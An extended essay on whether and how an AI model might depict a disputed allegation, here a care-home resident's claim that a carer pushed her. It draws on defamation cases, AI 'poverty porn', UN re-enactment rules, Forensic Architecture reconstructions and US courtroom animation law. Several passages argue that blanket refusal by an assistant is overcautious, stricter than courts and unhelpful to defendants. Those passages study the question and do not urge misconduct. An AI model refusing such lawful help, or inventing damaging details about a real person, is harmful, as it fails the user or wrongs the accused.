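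English courts distinguish saying that someone is guilty from saying that there are reasonable grounds to suspect her, or merely grounds to investigate. The less serious meanings are easier to defend, and a writer can aim for one of them through careful wording. But a picture of a palm against the resident's back shows guilt, and it is hard to see how anyone could draw "reasonable grounds to suspect" in a photographic style.

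A notice that says "AI-generated" does little to protect the carer, because viewers can know that nobody photographed the push and still believe that it happened. It is better for the notice to say whose account the picture shows and that the carer denies it. Courts read a publication as a whole, so accompanying text can defeat a libel claim. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a tabloid had printed pictures of two soap opera actors' faces on the bodies of people having sex. The text explained that the makers of a computer game had created the pictures without the actors' knowledge. The House of Lords held that the publication was not libellous, even though many readers would have looked only at the pictures and headlines.

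The newspaper's text made clear that the actors had not posed for the scene. The resident can't write an equivalent caption, because she believes the push took place. At most, she can honestly write that the push is disputed. The caption also helps only the people who see it, and anyone can crop it off and repost the picture. The maker may then have to answer for reposts that she could have foreseen.

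Supporters of depiction can reply that the same law applies to the resident's words. She may write "Paula Marsh pushed me down the stairs" and accept the legal risk. The law gives her defences if the accusation is true, if she reports it in good faith to a manager who has to investigate, or, in some cases, if publishing it serves the public interest. An assistant that refuses to draw what she may lawfully say is stricter than the courts. And since powerful people often threaten to sue truthful accusers, an assistant that avoided everything an accused person might object to would help them silence those accusers.

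This reply works for the accusation but not for the added detail. The resident wrote that she felt a push. If the assistant draws a two-handed shove and a snarl, she has published a more serious accusation than the one she wrote, and evidence of a light push would not prove that accusation. If she gives no details and the assistant picks the worst ones, she bears the legal risk for details the assistant guessed.

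It is less clear when the company behind the assistant would be liable. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist received ChatGPT output falsely stating that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the output. The resident already believes the claim. The company's position would probably be worse if it helped her make a video for her followers.

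Anyone who thinks the carer should be presumed innocent until proven guilty has a reason to object to the picture, whether or not she could win in court. The objection is much weaker if nobody could recognise her from the picture, for instance if it shows only a staircase and a fallen stick.

### What pictures do to the people they show

People shown suffering in a picture may also have reason to object to it. Charity workers have argued for decades about "poverty porn", which Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* (2023) defines as content that sensationalises or objectifies people in poverty, crisis or trauma, or that is meant to evoke pity. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues warned of an AI version, "poverty porn 2.0", in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (2025), a short article in a medical journal.

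Arsenii Alenichev of the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp collected more than 100 AI images from social media campaigns against hunger and sexual violence. DESIblitz, summarising a Guardian investigation, describes pictures of children huddled in muddy water and of an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. Stock photo sites were selling pictures with captions such as "Photorealistic kid in refugee camp". Alenichev said that organisations were turning to such pictures because they were cheap and because "you don't need to bother with consent and everything". His collection shows that the practice exists, but it is not a survey, and nobody knows how common the practice is.

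Alenichev also tested Midjourney. According to Sadki (2026), it would not produce pictures of Black African doctors helping poor and sick white children. A more complex prompt eventually produced the scene, but the doctor gradually became white in later versions. A witness who describes an unusual experience may likewise get a picture of a more typical one. Alenichev fears that the problem could get worse if AI pictures end up in the training data for later models.

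Labels don't remove this harm, since it doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. Benest (2025) points out in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* that the stock pictures were clearly labeled as AI-generated, but argues that they still objectify the communities they supposedly represent.

A defender can answer that photographers have produced the same clichés for a century, using real children. A 2023 campaign video against child marriage by Plan International's Dutch branch showed AI-generated images of a pregnant teenager and a girl with a black eye. The branch said it had used AI to protect "the privacy and dignity of real girls", although it now advises against depicting individual children with AI. In *The ethics of using AI imagery*, Hann (2025) adds that small organisations in poorer countries often can't afford photographers, and that it might be high-handed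 to call all AI imagery inherently problematic. Hann was one of Alenichev's co-authors, so the two sides' views are fairly close.

Alenichev himself praises a project that seems to be Exhibit A-i, since Hann's link for it leads to CNN's report. He warns that such work is expensive and slow, and that nobody can represent people responsibly if the aim is to cut corners and save money. An assistant that returns a picture in six seconds is open to this criticism. But it has one advantage over a stock library, because the person requesting the picture may also be its subject and can reject a stereotype.

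### The UN's re-enactments of rape

Consent becomes a harder question when a picture shows a real person's worst experience. The UN published a YouTube video about sexual violence in conflict that contained AI-generated "re-enactments". The video included a Burundian woman's account of how three men raped her in 1993. The UN removed it after the Guardian got in touch, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025). A UN Peacekeeping spokesperson said the video was more than a year old, showed "improper use of AI" and might pose "risks regarding information integrity" because it blended real footage with near-real artificial content.

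The UN's stated reason for removing the re-enactments was confusion between real and artificial footage. The spokesperson did not say that they had wronged the woman, or whether she had agreed to them. The UN did not renounce the general idea either, since the spokesperson said that it would go on supporting victims "through innovation and creative advocacy". The removal also took down the woman's account of what happened to her in 1993, which nobody had filmed, though the UN could have kept her words and removed only the pictures.

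Less than eight months later, the UN Department of Peace Operations had a formal rule. Its *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026), in force since 1 June, prohibits staff from using photorealistic AI images to depict violence, sexual violence, trauma, protest or displacement. The test is whether people could reasonably take the content to show or stand in for real people, places or events, and staff who are unsure should not use it. The department allows clearly unrealistic pictures on these subjects where real images would put someone at risk. Staff must first consult experts, get approval from the head of the department or mission and remove identifying details, and they must keep a label on the picture. The picture must also be explanatory and "not representative of lived experience or presented as legal testimony". Read literally, this excludes even a stylised drawing of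 what one survivor says happened to her, which is further than most opponents of realistic depiction would go.

The rule suits an organisation whose credibility in a war zone depends on people trusting its footage. The UN has photographers and lawyers and can tell a survivor's story in other ways. A care home resident may have only an assistant on her phone, so the same rule would put her at a greater disadvantage.

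Sexual scenes call for stricter treatment. The person asking may not be the victim, and may want the picture for gratification or revenge. *Audiovisual Generative AI and Conflict Resolution* (Vazquez Llorente, Gildea and anlen, 2024) reports that TikTok users made fake videos of Hamas's victims from real images of them, and calls on governments to criminalise making sexual imagery without consent. The UK Parliament did so for realistic intimate images of adults in 2025. Even when a survivor asks for a picture of her own rape, a realistic one would also be a sexual image of the man she accuses, who has not agreed to it. If she was a child at the time, the picture would be illegal in many countries, including the UK, even though it isn't a photograph. An assistant can refuse to make any of these pictures without doubting the survivor, and can still help her write down what happened.

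### Requests that stay private

The resident may say she wants the picture only for herself. Aid organisations have different rules on unpublished images. A 2024 NetHope code of conduct, which Jumbert quotes, commits signatories not to make photorealistic AI images of vulnerable groups "for the purposes of publication". The UN rule also covers internal material, with a narrow exception for training.

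Most of the case against realistic depiction weakens when nobody else sees the picture. A picture that stays on the resident's phone can't make anyone doubt a genuine video. It doesn't defame the carer, because defamation requires an audience. If the resident shows it to her daughter, that may count as publication, but so would telling her about the push. The resident can also consent to a picture of her own fall. The exception is a sexual image of another real person, which wrongs that person even if nobody else sees it.

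The remaining risk is that other people see the picture. The resident may mean it when she says the picture is private, then post it after an angry meeting with the manager, and the assistant won't know. The carer could lose her job over a sharp image that shows her real face and is framed like a still from a security camera. A soft-edged picture of a woman falling, with nobody recognisable behind her, would do the carer little harm if it leaked.

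The argument therefore supports refusing the second picture even in private, but gives little reason to refuse the first. The resident also loses less from that refusal than it may seem, because she already knows what Paula Marsh looks like. A photographic likeness would mainly help her convince other people.

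## The case for drawings and models that show their gaps

An assistant can refuse to show Paula Marsh's face on the stairs and still draw the fall. This middle view allows a depiction if nobody could mistake it for footage and it visibly leaves out any details missing from the account. A pencil sketch of the carer snarling with both hands out would meet the first condition but fail the second, because the snarl and the hands are invented.

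The best-developed methods come from investigators and journalists who wanted to show places that cameras could not enter. An assistant can use only some of these methods because it has seconds to work rather than months.

### Building the place with the witness

Forensic Architecture, a research agency at Goldsmiths, University of London, interviews witnesses while they explore and correct a 3D model of the place where an event happened. It calls this "situated testimony". Its best-known use concerned Saydnaya, a military prison north of Damascus that the Syrian government kept closed to journalists and monitors. In April 2016 the agency and Amnesty International met five survivors in Istanbul. Forensic Architecture's *Torture in Saydnaya Prison* describes the preparation, and the agency's founder, the architect Eyal Weizman (2020), in *The Architecture of Memory*, explains how such interviews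 usually run:

1. The researchers build a rough model. For Saydnaya they used satellite images and written interviews that Amnesty had already carried out.
2. The witness sketches a plan from above and marks where he was in relation to rooms, objects and other people.
3. An architect raises walls from the plan and lowers the viewpoint to eye level.
4. The witness corrects the model. The Saydnaya survivors measured rooms, moved doors and windows, and added objects from blankets to torture tools.
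5. The corrections bring back more memories, which lead to more corrections.

The change of viewpoint matters because people remember a scene both as they saw it and as a layout that includes what was behind them. Prisoners also used small details to measure larger spaces. A man who remembered the pattern of stones in one floor tile could work out the tile's size and then, by counting tiles, the size of his cell.

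The researchers had to reconstruct much of the prison from what detainees had heard, because detainees covered their eyes whenever a guard came in. According to Goldsmiths' *Syrian torture survivors rebuild brutal Saydnaya Prison online*, the researchers played tones at different volumes and asked witnesses which one matched a particular incident. They also asked witnesses to choose between echoes, to estimate how large a cell, stairwell or corridor was. Simulated sounds of doors, locks and footsteps prompted further memories. A witness could be exact about what he had heard and leave the rest of the room empty, whereas an image generator would have filled it with invented details.

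In another case, a woman who had survived a drone strike in Pakistan kept moving a fan in the model of her house, from the ceiling to the floor of the room and then to the courtyard. She later recalled finding human flesh on its blades, according to the ICA, a London arts centre that exhibited the agency's work. A finished picture with the fan in the courtyard would hide that she had tried three positions. Weizman himself calls this back-and-forth volatile because the reconstruction can mix with the original memory and distort it.

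### Errors and disagreements

The survivors' memories did not always match the building. One man whom guards had beaten in a straight corridor remembered a spherical space with all the cells facing him. Weizman values such errors because they convey something about total imprisonment that a correct plan would miss. He also argues that they confirm, to a certain extent, that the experience was intense. That argument needs care when somebody's guilt is at stake, because an investigator can't count both errors and accurate memories in the witness's favour. If an error makes abuse more probable, an accurate memory must make it less probable.

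A single model built from five people's memories can also hide where they differed, although the online version of Saydnaya lets visitors hear individual testimonies. The agency kept the accounts separate in a later case. In 2017 Dean Issacharoff, a former Israeli officer, confessed to beating a Palestinian man in Hebron. After prosecutors investigated, the government closed the case and claimed that his organisation, Breaking the Silence, had lied. Forensic Architecture's *The Beating of Faisal al-Natsheh* explains how Issacharoff and two Palestinian witnesses each placed the people in a virtual-reality copy of the street. The researchers overlaid the three versions, compared them with photographs and video from that day, and found that the versions supported each other.

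That agreement is stronger evidence than a resemblance between three AI pictures, because the witnesses chose the positions. It is still weaker than it looks, because the confession had been public for some time, the two Palestinian witnesses were brothers, and the agency was working in partnership with the group accused of lying. But anyone who disagrees can at least see where each witness placed each soldier.

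### Testing an account against the model

Because a model has dimensions, a witness's account can turn out to be inconsistent with it. One Saydnaya detainee described sunlight falling on a particular part of his cell at a certain time of day. He placed the cell in the model, the researchers simulated the sun, and the light fell where he had said. The researcher Stefan Laxness told AFP that this "in some sense" validated the man and his story (*London lab recreates horrors of war with 3D technology*, 2016).

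A match adds more when the test could easily have failed. If the light would fit for every man who had been in that cell, but for only one in four who had made the story up, the likelihood ratio is 4. If someone had tried several orientations until the light fitted, the ratio would be close to 1. A match is also evidence only that he was in the cell, and little evidence of what the guards did to him there.

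Forensic Architecture has tested a denial in the same way. In 2006 neo-Nazis murdered Halit Yozgat at the desk of his internet café in Kassel, Germany, while an intelligence agent, Andreas Temme, sat a few metres away. According to the group, Temme claimed not to have heard the shots, smelled the gunpowder or seen the body. The researchers built the café at full size, used a police video to re-enact Temme's departure, and simulated sound, smell and lines of sight. They took times from computer and phone records, which let them plot several possible sequences of events rather than one, according to the art platform e-flux. They concluded that Temme's account was untrue.

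A measured plan of the back stairs would allow a cruder test. Suppose each step is 25 cm deep and 18 cm high, the carer's shoulder is 135 cm above her feet, and the resident's upper back is 120 cm above hers. The distance from shoulder to back combines the horizontal and vertical gaps:

Two steps apart: √(50² + 51²) ≈ 71 cm

Four steps apart: √(100² + 87²) ≈ 133 cm

An arm is roughly 70 cm long. At two steps, the carer could just about push the resident. At four she couldn't, even if she leaned well forward, though she could still have reached out and missed. The resident never said how far behind her the carer was, so the plan doesn't yet settle what happened. It does show the manager why it's worth asking each woman separately how far apart they were.

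### Testimony in ink

Journalists have used drawings where they had witnesses but no footage. *Reeducated*, a virtual-reality film from The New Yorker, reconstructs a detention camp in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government held as many as a million people, most of them Muslims. According to the Pulitzer Center, the reporter Ben Mauk realised that three men living in Kazakhstan had been in the same camp at the same time. In December 2019 he flew to Kazakhstan with the director Sam Wolson and the artist Matt Huynh to interview them. La Biennale di Venezia (2021) describes the film as pen-and-brush illustration based on the men's testimony, survivors' sketches and satellite photos.

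The reporters could compare three accounts of one place, but the film meets only the first of the two conditions. Viewers can see from the brushwork that the guards were drawn, not filmed, but they can't see which parts of the guards a witness described. The film's composer, Jon Bernson, told XRMust, in *Decoding XR*, that every sound had to be created from descriptions of what each space might sound like, and that the aim was for each scene to feel "as if it had been captured live".

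### What film-makers and newsrooms require

Guidance on AI re-enactment recommends disclosure and care more often than visible gaps. In guidelines published in September 2024, the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers, advised film-makers to take as much care over a generated image as over a traditional re-creation. Stephanie Jenkins, one of the Alliance's directors, says in Nieman Lab's *Documentary filmmakers publish new AI ethics guidelines. Are news broadcasters next?* (2024) that in an ordinary re-enactment a person places the fruit bowl on the table and is accountable for it. Her colleague Rachel Antell adds that the cost of actors and cameras forces people to do research, while AI images are "free and fast".

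The alliance recommends a cue sheet that records the prompt, date, software version and reference materials for every generated item. An assistant could write one automatically and also list which details came from the witness and which the assistant chose. That list would be more useful to Paula Marsh than the software version.

Newsrooms differ on what they allow. CBS News told Nieman Lab in 2024 that it did not let staff use AI to recreate historical events. The BBC's *Guidance* on AI rules out using generative AI to create news content directly but allows exemptions for uses such as graphics, which comes close to separating a floor plan from a photographic scene. Under the BBC's general accuracy rules, in *Section 3*, journalists should also be open about what they don't know and should normally attribute allegations they can't corroborate. A model policy from the journalism institute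 Poynter (2025) would let newsrooms use AI to show something nobody could photograph, with a label explaining how and why they made it.

WITNESS's *Submission to Call for Contributions* (2025), written with the alliance and a studio at MIT, comes closest to the middle view. It warns that AI tools automatically "fill in the gaps" with invented details, but supports using them to visualise recorded testimony where the original images are missing.

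Some broadcasters are moving towards realism instead. Creamer (2026), in *ITV Exposure doc to use AI for drama recon*, reports that a British current-affairs programme used AI for dramatic reconstruction in a film about the liquid bomb plot. C21Media's *Nelonen, Warner Bros Int'l prep true crime series using generative AI scenes* describes a Finnish series whose dramatised scenes come entirely from generative AI. Courts had already tried the bomb plot case, and juries had convicted several men, but no one has tested the resident's allegation.

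### What an assistant could draw for the resident

An assistant can use simpler versions of these methods, even if it has no image generator.

| Technique | On the back stairs | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | Shows who was above whom | A dot on one step implies a known distance |
| Numbered sequence | Shows the order the resident gave | Neat boxes can suggest that nothing happened in between |
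| Silhouettes | Show two people without faces | Size and posture can still suggest force |
| Blanks | Mark the carer's hands as "not stated" | A blank over the hands may look like concealment |
| Two panels | Put both women's versions side by side | The version with less detail may look evasive |

The plan would show the stairs from above as a strip of parallel lines, with a zigzag break across it because the resident didn't say how many steps there were. A circle marks the resident, with an arrow pointing down towards the landing. A shaded band marks the carer instead of a circle. It covers all the steps above the resident and is labelled "Paula Marsh, somewhere here". The plan leaves out the handrail, the lighting and the door, which a note in the margin lists as not stated. Another note marks the plan as not to scale.

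The sequence would have five boxes, each with the resident's claim and what she left open:

1. She goes down the back stairs after lunch, with Paula Marsh behind her. Distance not stated.
2. Marsh tells her to hurry up. Tone not stated.
3. She feels Marsh push her. Hand, force and place on the body not stated.
4. She falls to the landing. How she fell is not stated.
5. She lies there "a long time" before anyone comes. Minutes not stated.

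Box 3 is hard to draw. Even a stick figure would need an arm to show the push, and an arm touching the resident's back would show contact from a viewpoint that neither woman had. The assistant could draw only the resident's outline and print "I felt her push me" beside it. That drawing would show very little, but it would accurately report what she can know.

If the carer's version is available, the assistant should draw it in a second row, in the same style and at the same size. In box 3 of her row, the resident misses a step, and in box 4 the carer reaches out too late. She hasn't said whether she told the resident to hurry up, so her box 2 should be labelled "not addressed", which leaves open whether she agrees. If the assistant knows her version only because the resident typed it in, it should note that on the row.

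### False authority and weak diagrams

A drawing can persuade people of something false. A reviewer for XRMust wrote that *Reeducated* could "change you at your core", and a skilled film about an invented camp might do the same. Experimenters have compared still visuals with animation, but a still diagram of the push would also present the resident's accusation. Defenders of drawings can accept this, since they want to keep details that no witness supplied from swaying viewers. A viewer who believes the resident after seeing the five boxes has at least believed her own claims.

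Technical drawings can also seem more reliable than they are. *Case*, a critical essay in the journal nonsite, objects that publicity for an exhibition of Forensic Architecture's work made tools such as 3D modelling sound like "unimpeachable witnesses". People associate plans with surveyors, so a manager might trust a tidy plan of the stairs more than the same claims in a letter. Forensic Architecture also takes sides. Weizman told the Guardian's Wainwright that the Saydnaya model was meant to get the prison shut down and to keep Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, out of any peace deal. And courts don't always get to examine such work. Allen and Corna, in *Bearing Witness*, describe a virtual-reality model that tested what London police officers could have seen when one of them shot Mark Duggan in 2011. The family's lawyers had commissioned it for a civil case, but the parties settled before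 anyone could use it.

One remedy is to draw remembered parts differently from measured ones, for example with wavering lines, and to show a range of positions wherever the witness gave none. Another is to publish the model so that others can check it. For Saydnaya, such checks have become possible since Assad's fall in December 2024. The New York Times has built a model of the prison from more than 130 videos, according to the Online Journalism Awards, and the Syrian journalist Amer Matar's team scanned the building with 3D cameras, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Comparing these records room by room with the model built from memory would show how well five people had reconstructed the prison.

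People can still call a reconstruction fake when its style is unrealistic. Assad's supporters dismissed the 2016 model as "special effects", and Assad called it a fabrication, according to ICA's *Torture in Saydnaya Prison*.

Campaigners may have the opposite worry, that a diagram will move nobody. Defenders can point to *Reeducated*, which won a Peabody Award and an Emmy, according to the virtual reality podcast Voices of VR. But it had an artist, a composer and three men telling their own stories, all of which a floor plan with a shaded band lacks. The resident could record herself reading her account to accompany the five boxes.

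The plan is probably more useful than a dramatic picture for her complaint to the manager, because it shows what to ask next. It would be weaker in a public campaign. Defenders of drawings have to accept that, but they still prefer the plan because a picture of the push would be just as moving if the resident had in fact slipped.

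## The case for depiction under conditions, as in court

An American court might well allow the animation of the push that defenders of drawings want to avoid. The resident's lawyer could ask to show the jury an animation in which the carer, Paula Marsh, pushes her down the stairs, and Marsh's lawyer could ask to show one in which Marsh reaches out too late. Neither side has to wait until someone has established what happened, because that is the purpose of the trial. Those who want AI assistants to follow the courts conclude that a one-sided depiction of a disputed event can be legitimate under certain conditions. Their argument depends largely on whether those conditions can work outside a courtroom.

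### Animations and simulations

American courts treat a computer-made picture of an event differently depending on where its content comes from. *People v. Duenas* (2012), a murder case decided by the Supreme Court of California, sets out the distinction.

| | Animation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Shows what a witness says happened | Computes what happened from data |
| Status in court | An aid to understanding testimony | Evidence in its own right |
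| What its backers must show first | That it fairly and accurately represents the testimony | That the method is sound; in California, that scientists in the field generally accept any new technique |
| On the back stairs | Two figures move as the resident described | A program calculates where she would land after a push and after a slip |

Animations and simulations need different foundations because they can go wrong in different ways. If the resident is lying, an animation of her account will be false however well the animator works, so the carer's lawyer will question the resident. A simulation could be wrong even if everyone is honest, because somebody entered the wrong height for the steps or the program treats a falling body as a rigid block. The carer's lawyer would then need an expert to examine the inputs and the equations. The simulated sunlight in the Saydnaya cell belongs in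 this second category.

AI video fits neither category well. The resident would offer her clip as an animation of her account, but the model would have supplied the speed and direction of her fall. If a viewer concludes from the clip that people fall this way when pushed, they are treating it as a simulation, and nobody has validated it as one.

In *People v. Hood* (1997), the California Court of Appeal refused to apply the test for new scientific techniques to computer animations. It regarded the animations as "a mechanized version of what a human animator does", with experts supplying the information and the computer only drawing it. That reasoning doesn't cover a generator that produces movements no expert supplied.

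### Federal Rule of Evidence 107

Until December 2024, US federal judges regulated illustrative aids (visuals that help people understand evidence or argument but are not evidence themselves) under their general power to run a trial. Rule 107 took effect that month, and Glover, Patel and Yu (2025), in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, describe it as the first codified standard for such aids in federal trials. The rule doesn't bind state courts, which hear most cases about assaults and falls, but it clearly states conditions that a supporter of this view might borrow.

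Under *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids* (2024), a judge may allow an aid unless certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its usefulness in helping people understand. The dangers are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay and wasting time. Because they must substantially outweigh the aid's usefulness, the judge may let the jury see it even if the two are about equal.

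A judge could apply this test to individual details of the resident's animation. Showing who was above whom on the stairs helps jurors follow her testimony and carries little risk. A snarl on the carer's face could easily prejudice them and wouldn't help them follow her testimony, since she never mentioned one. According to the drafting committee's note, published with the *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a judge can order changes to an aid instead of banning it, so the judge could have the face blanked out. The note also highlights the danger that an aid might look like real evidence of the disputed event, and a photorealistic clip of the push seems to be about the clearest possible example.

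An aid that passes the test is still not evidence, so jurors may not treat it as proof of any fact. The committee avoided the term "demonstrative evidence" because courts had used it in different senses. In *Duenas*, it means what the federal rule calls an illustrative aid. The note lists computer simulations among possible illustrative aids, so under the federal rule a lawyer's purpose in showing something matters more than how it was made.

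Jurors may take an aid into the jury room only if all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. The committee worried that jurors who had the aid in front of them without the witness or the lawyer might give too much weight to the testimony it accompanied or misunderstand its purpose. If the aid does go into the jury room, the judge must tell jurors, at any party's request, that it is not proof of any fact.

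Whenever practicable, the aid must also go into the trial record. A higher court can then compare it with the testimony.

Under Rule 107, the trial judge decides whether to require advance notice. Many courts do require it, because the other side needs time to find mistakes in a complex animation. But the committee recognised that early disclosure can reveal how a lawyer plans to question a witness.

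### What an animation has to match

*Duenas* shows how lenient the test for an animation can be. In October 1997, Enrique Duenas shot and killed Michael Hoenig, a Los Angeles County sheriff's deputy who had tried to stop him as he rode his bicycle. To help show that the killing was premeditated, prosecutors played the jury a four-minute animation. Carley Ward, an expert in the biomechanics of injury, made it with her son Parris, who creates computer graphics for trials. They measured the scene with a surveyor's tool, examined the patrol car and the deputy's bulletproof vest, and consulted the coroner and a blood-spatter expert.

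The result consisted mostly of still images seen from changing angles, with red lines for the paths of the bullets, and looked nothing like footage. The figures were generic, with indistinct, expressionless faces. Autopsy photographs appeared between the drawn scenes.

Duenas argued on appeal that the animation was speculative. It placed the gunman where investigators had found the shell casings, but casings bounce, and officers or paramedics might have kicked them while trying to save the deputy. The Supreme Court of California replied that the animation had to represent the expert's opinion accurately, which it did, rather than represent the crime with indisputable accuracy. Duenas was really objecting to the opinion, which he had been free to challenge at trial. The judges accepted that the order of the last three shots was speculative, since Parris Ward had admitted to numbering them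 arbitrarily, but they thought it didn't matter because those shots had hit only vehicles.

An animation can therefore meet this test and still show something that never happened. In admitting it, the court is only letting a witness explain her claim before the jury decides whether to believe it.

The same test is harder to satisfy than it appears, because the animation has to match the testimony in the details that matter. Under the federal rules, an ordinary witness may generally testify only from personal knowledge, so the resident could not describe the carer's face and hands. The Wards had physical evidence for where the gunman stood, but the resident can say only that the carer was behind her. An assistant that applied the fidelity test strictly would produce something close to the drawings that show their gaps, though it could animate them.

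Courts are less strict than that in practice, partly because they trust jurors to follow warnings. Duenas also argued that the animation made the prosecution's case seem more scientifically certain than it was. The judges pointed out that Parris Ward had called the animation an illustrative tool, that the prosecutor had admitted nobody knew the exact positions, and that the trial judge had told jurors it was "not a film of what actually occurred". They were "confident" that the jurors had understood. Mock-jury studies and experiments on warnings can test whether jurors do understand such warnings.

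An animation that matches an expert's opinion may still be inadmissible if the evidence does not support that opinion. Without this limit, a party could get a guess shown in court by finding an expert to adopt it. In *Dunkle v. State* (2006), which the *Duenas* judges distinguished from their own case, an Oklahoma court ruled that a trial judge was wrong to admit four animations, because the evidence did not adequately support the expert conclusions they showed. In *People v. Caro* (2019), California's Supreme Court said that the animation must accurately depict the expert's opinion, the opinion must fairly represent the evidence, the judge must give a proper limiting instruction, and the animation must pass the usual balancing of its value against its dangers. That passage is quoted in *Corona v. City of Riverside*, a later ruling excerpted by Alexi, a legal research company. The appeal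 court in *Corona* upheld a judge's decision to exclude animations that the expert considered accurate.

### Animations for the defence

The accused can use these rules too. James Hood shot a former employee seven times in his office in 1992. A jury had earlier acquitted the man of killing Hood's wife. Prosecutors said Hood had planned the shooting, while Hood said the man had threatened him and was pulling out a gun. Each side showed its own animation to the jury at Hood's trial.

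The prosecutor had asked for an animation without a figure of Hood, and said he wanted to show only what the evidence revealed about the victim's actions. After the first trial ended in a hung jury, the defence decided that its own animation could be more accurate and made another. The second jury convicted Hood. He challenged the prosecution's animation on appeal, but the California Court of Appeal gave several reasons for thinking that it had not unduly swayed the jurors. They had heard how its makers prepared it, the trial judge had told them that neither animation was an exact re-creation, and they had seen the defence's contradictory version. The court also called the prosecution's animation "clinical and emotionless".

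Nobody can tell from one verdict whether the two animations offset each other. But Hood at least had a chance to show his version and time to correct it.

George Zimmerman's lawyers used an animation at his 2013 trial in Florida. Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer, had shot Trayvon Martin, an unarmed 17-year-old, and claimed self-defence. The animation showed Martin striking him. Prosecutors objected that it didn't depict the fight accurately. Judge Debra Nelson refused to admit it as evidence, so jurors could not take it into the jury room, but she let the defence show it during closing argument. The jury acquitted Zimmerman.

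The compromise was much like the one now in Rule 107, but prosecutors could question only the animator about his choices. They could not ask Zimmerman whether the blows had looked like that because he did not testify, although jurors heard his recorded police interviews. Martin, whose conduct was in dispute, was dead and could not give his own account.

In December 2024, with no jury present, Florida judge Andrew Siegel put on a virtual-reality headset to view a defendant's account of a confrontation at a wedding venue. The venue's owner, Miguel Albisu, faced charges of aggravated assault for drawing a gun. He said he had acted in self-defense, and his lawyers asked Siegel to dismiss the charges under the state's "stand your ground" law. The headset showed a computer-generated version of the scene from where Albisu said he had stood, with people closing in around him.

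This viewpoint has an advantage over a side view because somebody really had it. But it also gives the viewer an unusually strong reason to sympathise with that person, because the others appear to be closing in on the viewer. The makers also still have to decide how near the others stand and how angry they look, and the parties may disagree about exactly those details.

An honest first-person view from the resident's position on the back stairs would show the steps in front of her, perhaps her own feet, and then a lurch. It wouldn't show Paula Marsh. The carer's view would show much more, including her own hand reaching forward, so a rule that favoured first-person depictions would help the carer more than the resident.

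An assistant that refused to depict any alleged violence would turn away people in Hood's and Albisu's position as well as people who say they are victims. A defendant who can't afford an animator might be among those who most need the help.

### *State v. Horcasitas*

The clearest judicial limit so far on AI depiction comes from Arizona. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey at a traffic light in a Phoenix suburb. Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, had got out of his truck and was walking towards Horcasitas's vehicle. A court vacated the first jury's guilty verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

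At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's relatives and friends described how his death had affected them. Last came a video in which Pelkey seemed to address the court. His sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled to write her own statement and then thought of presenting one in his voice. AI generated his face and voice, and Wales wrote every word of the script, as she told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*.

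The figure introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" that used his picture and voice profile, according to *After an Arizona man was shot*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR that WBHM carried. The introduction didn't mention who had written the words. The video also included real footage of Pelkey. The figure told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness. It did not ask for any particular sentence.

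The judge, Todd Lang, told the family, "I loved that AI," and said he felt that the forgiveness was genuine. The longer extract in PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) is more ambiguous. Lang noted that the family had angrily demanded the maximum sentence, yet had let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it". So he knew that the family had shaped the message, but he also spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" as if he had learned something about Pelkey.

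Lang then imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. The sentence was the standard term and the longest available, because prosecutors had not alleged any aggravating factors.

Horcasitas appealed. His lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that the video had "undue emotional weight" and gave the words an air of authenticity they would have lacked if a relative had read them aloud. According to an Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News, she added that the video didn't disclose who wrote the words, that there was no evidence they matched Pelkey's views, and that Horcasitas had no meaningful opportunity to rebut them.

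According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the state argued that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, the two had been close, and the message was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos that families show at sentencing. Prosecutors also denied that Lang had relied on the video.

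Because the defence had not objected at the hearing, the Arizona Court of Appeals reviewed the case only for fundamental error, a demanding standard meant for mistakes serious enough to deprive a defendant of a fair proceeding. Horcasitas met that standard, and on 30 September 2026 the three judges upheld his conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing.

The judges compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier Arizona case, *State v. Rose*. Those photographs had come close to the limit of what a sentencing court may see, but they recorded a real moment. The judges wrote that the AI video "crossed that line" because it did not reflect actual events. It showed Pelkey's thoughts as his sister imagined them.

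The state's argument about reliability fails for the same reason. Suppose Wales knew her brother extremely well and correctly predicted what he would have said. The court would have had good evidence of her belief about him, and she could have told the judge what she believed in her own voice. The video turned that belief into a statement by Pelkey. In the judges' words, it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought and said.

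This is also why they held that "no disclaimer could cure that error". The opening notice made clear to the judge that he was watching an AI-made figure, not real footage, but it didn't correct the misattribution. The figure still spoke as "I" and even told the court that the video was "a true representation" of who Pelkey had been. By contrast, the text that defeated the soap opera actors' libel claim told readers that the picture was false. A notice stating that Wales had written every word would have been more honest, but the judges' wording rules out that remedy too.

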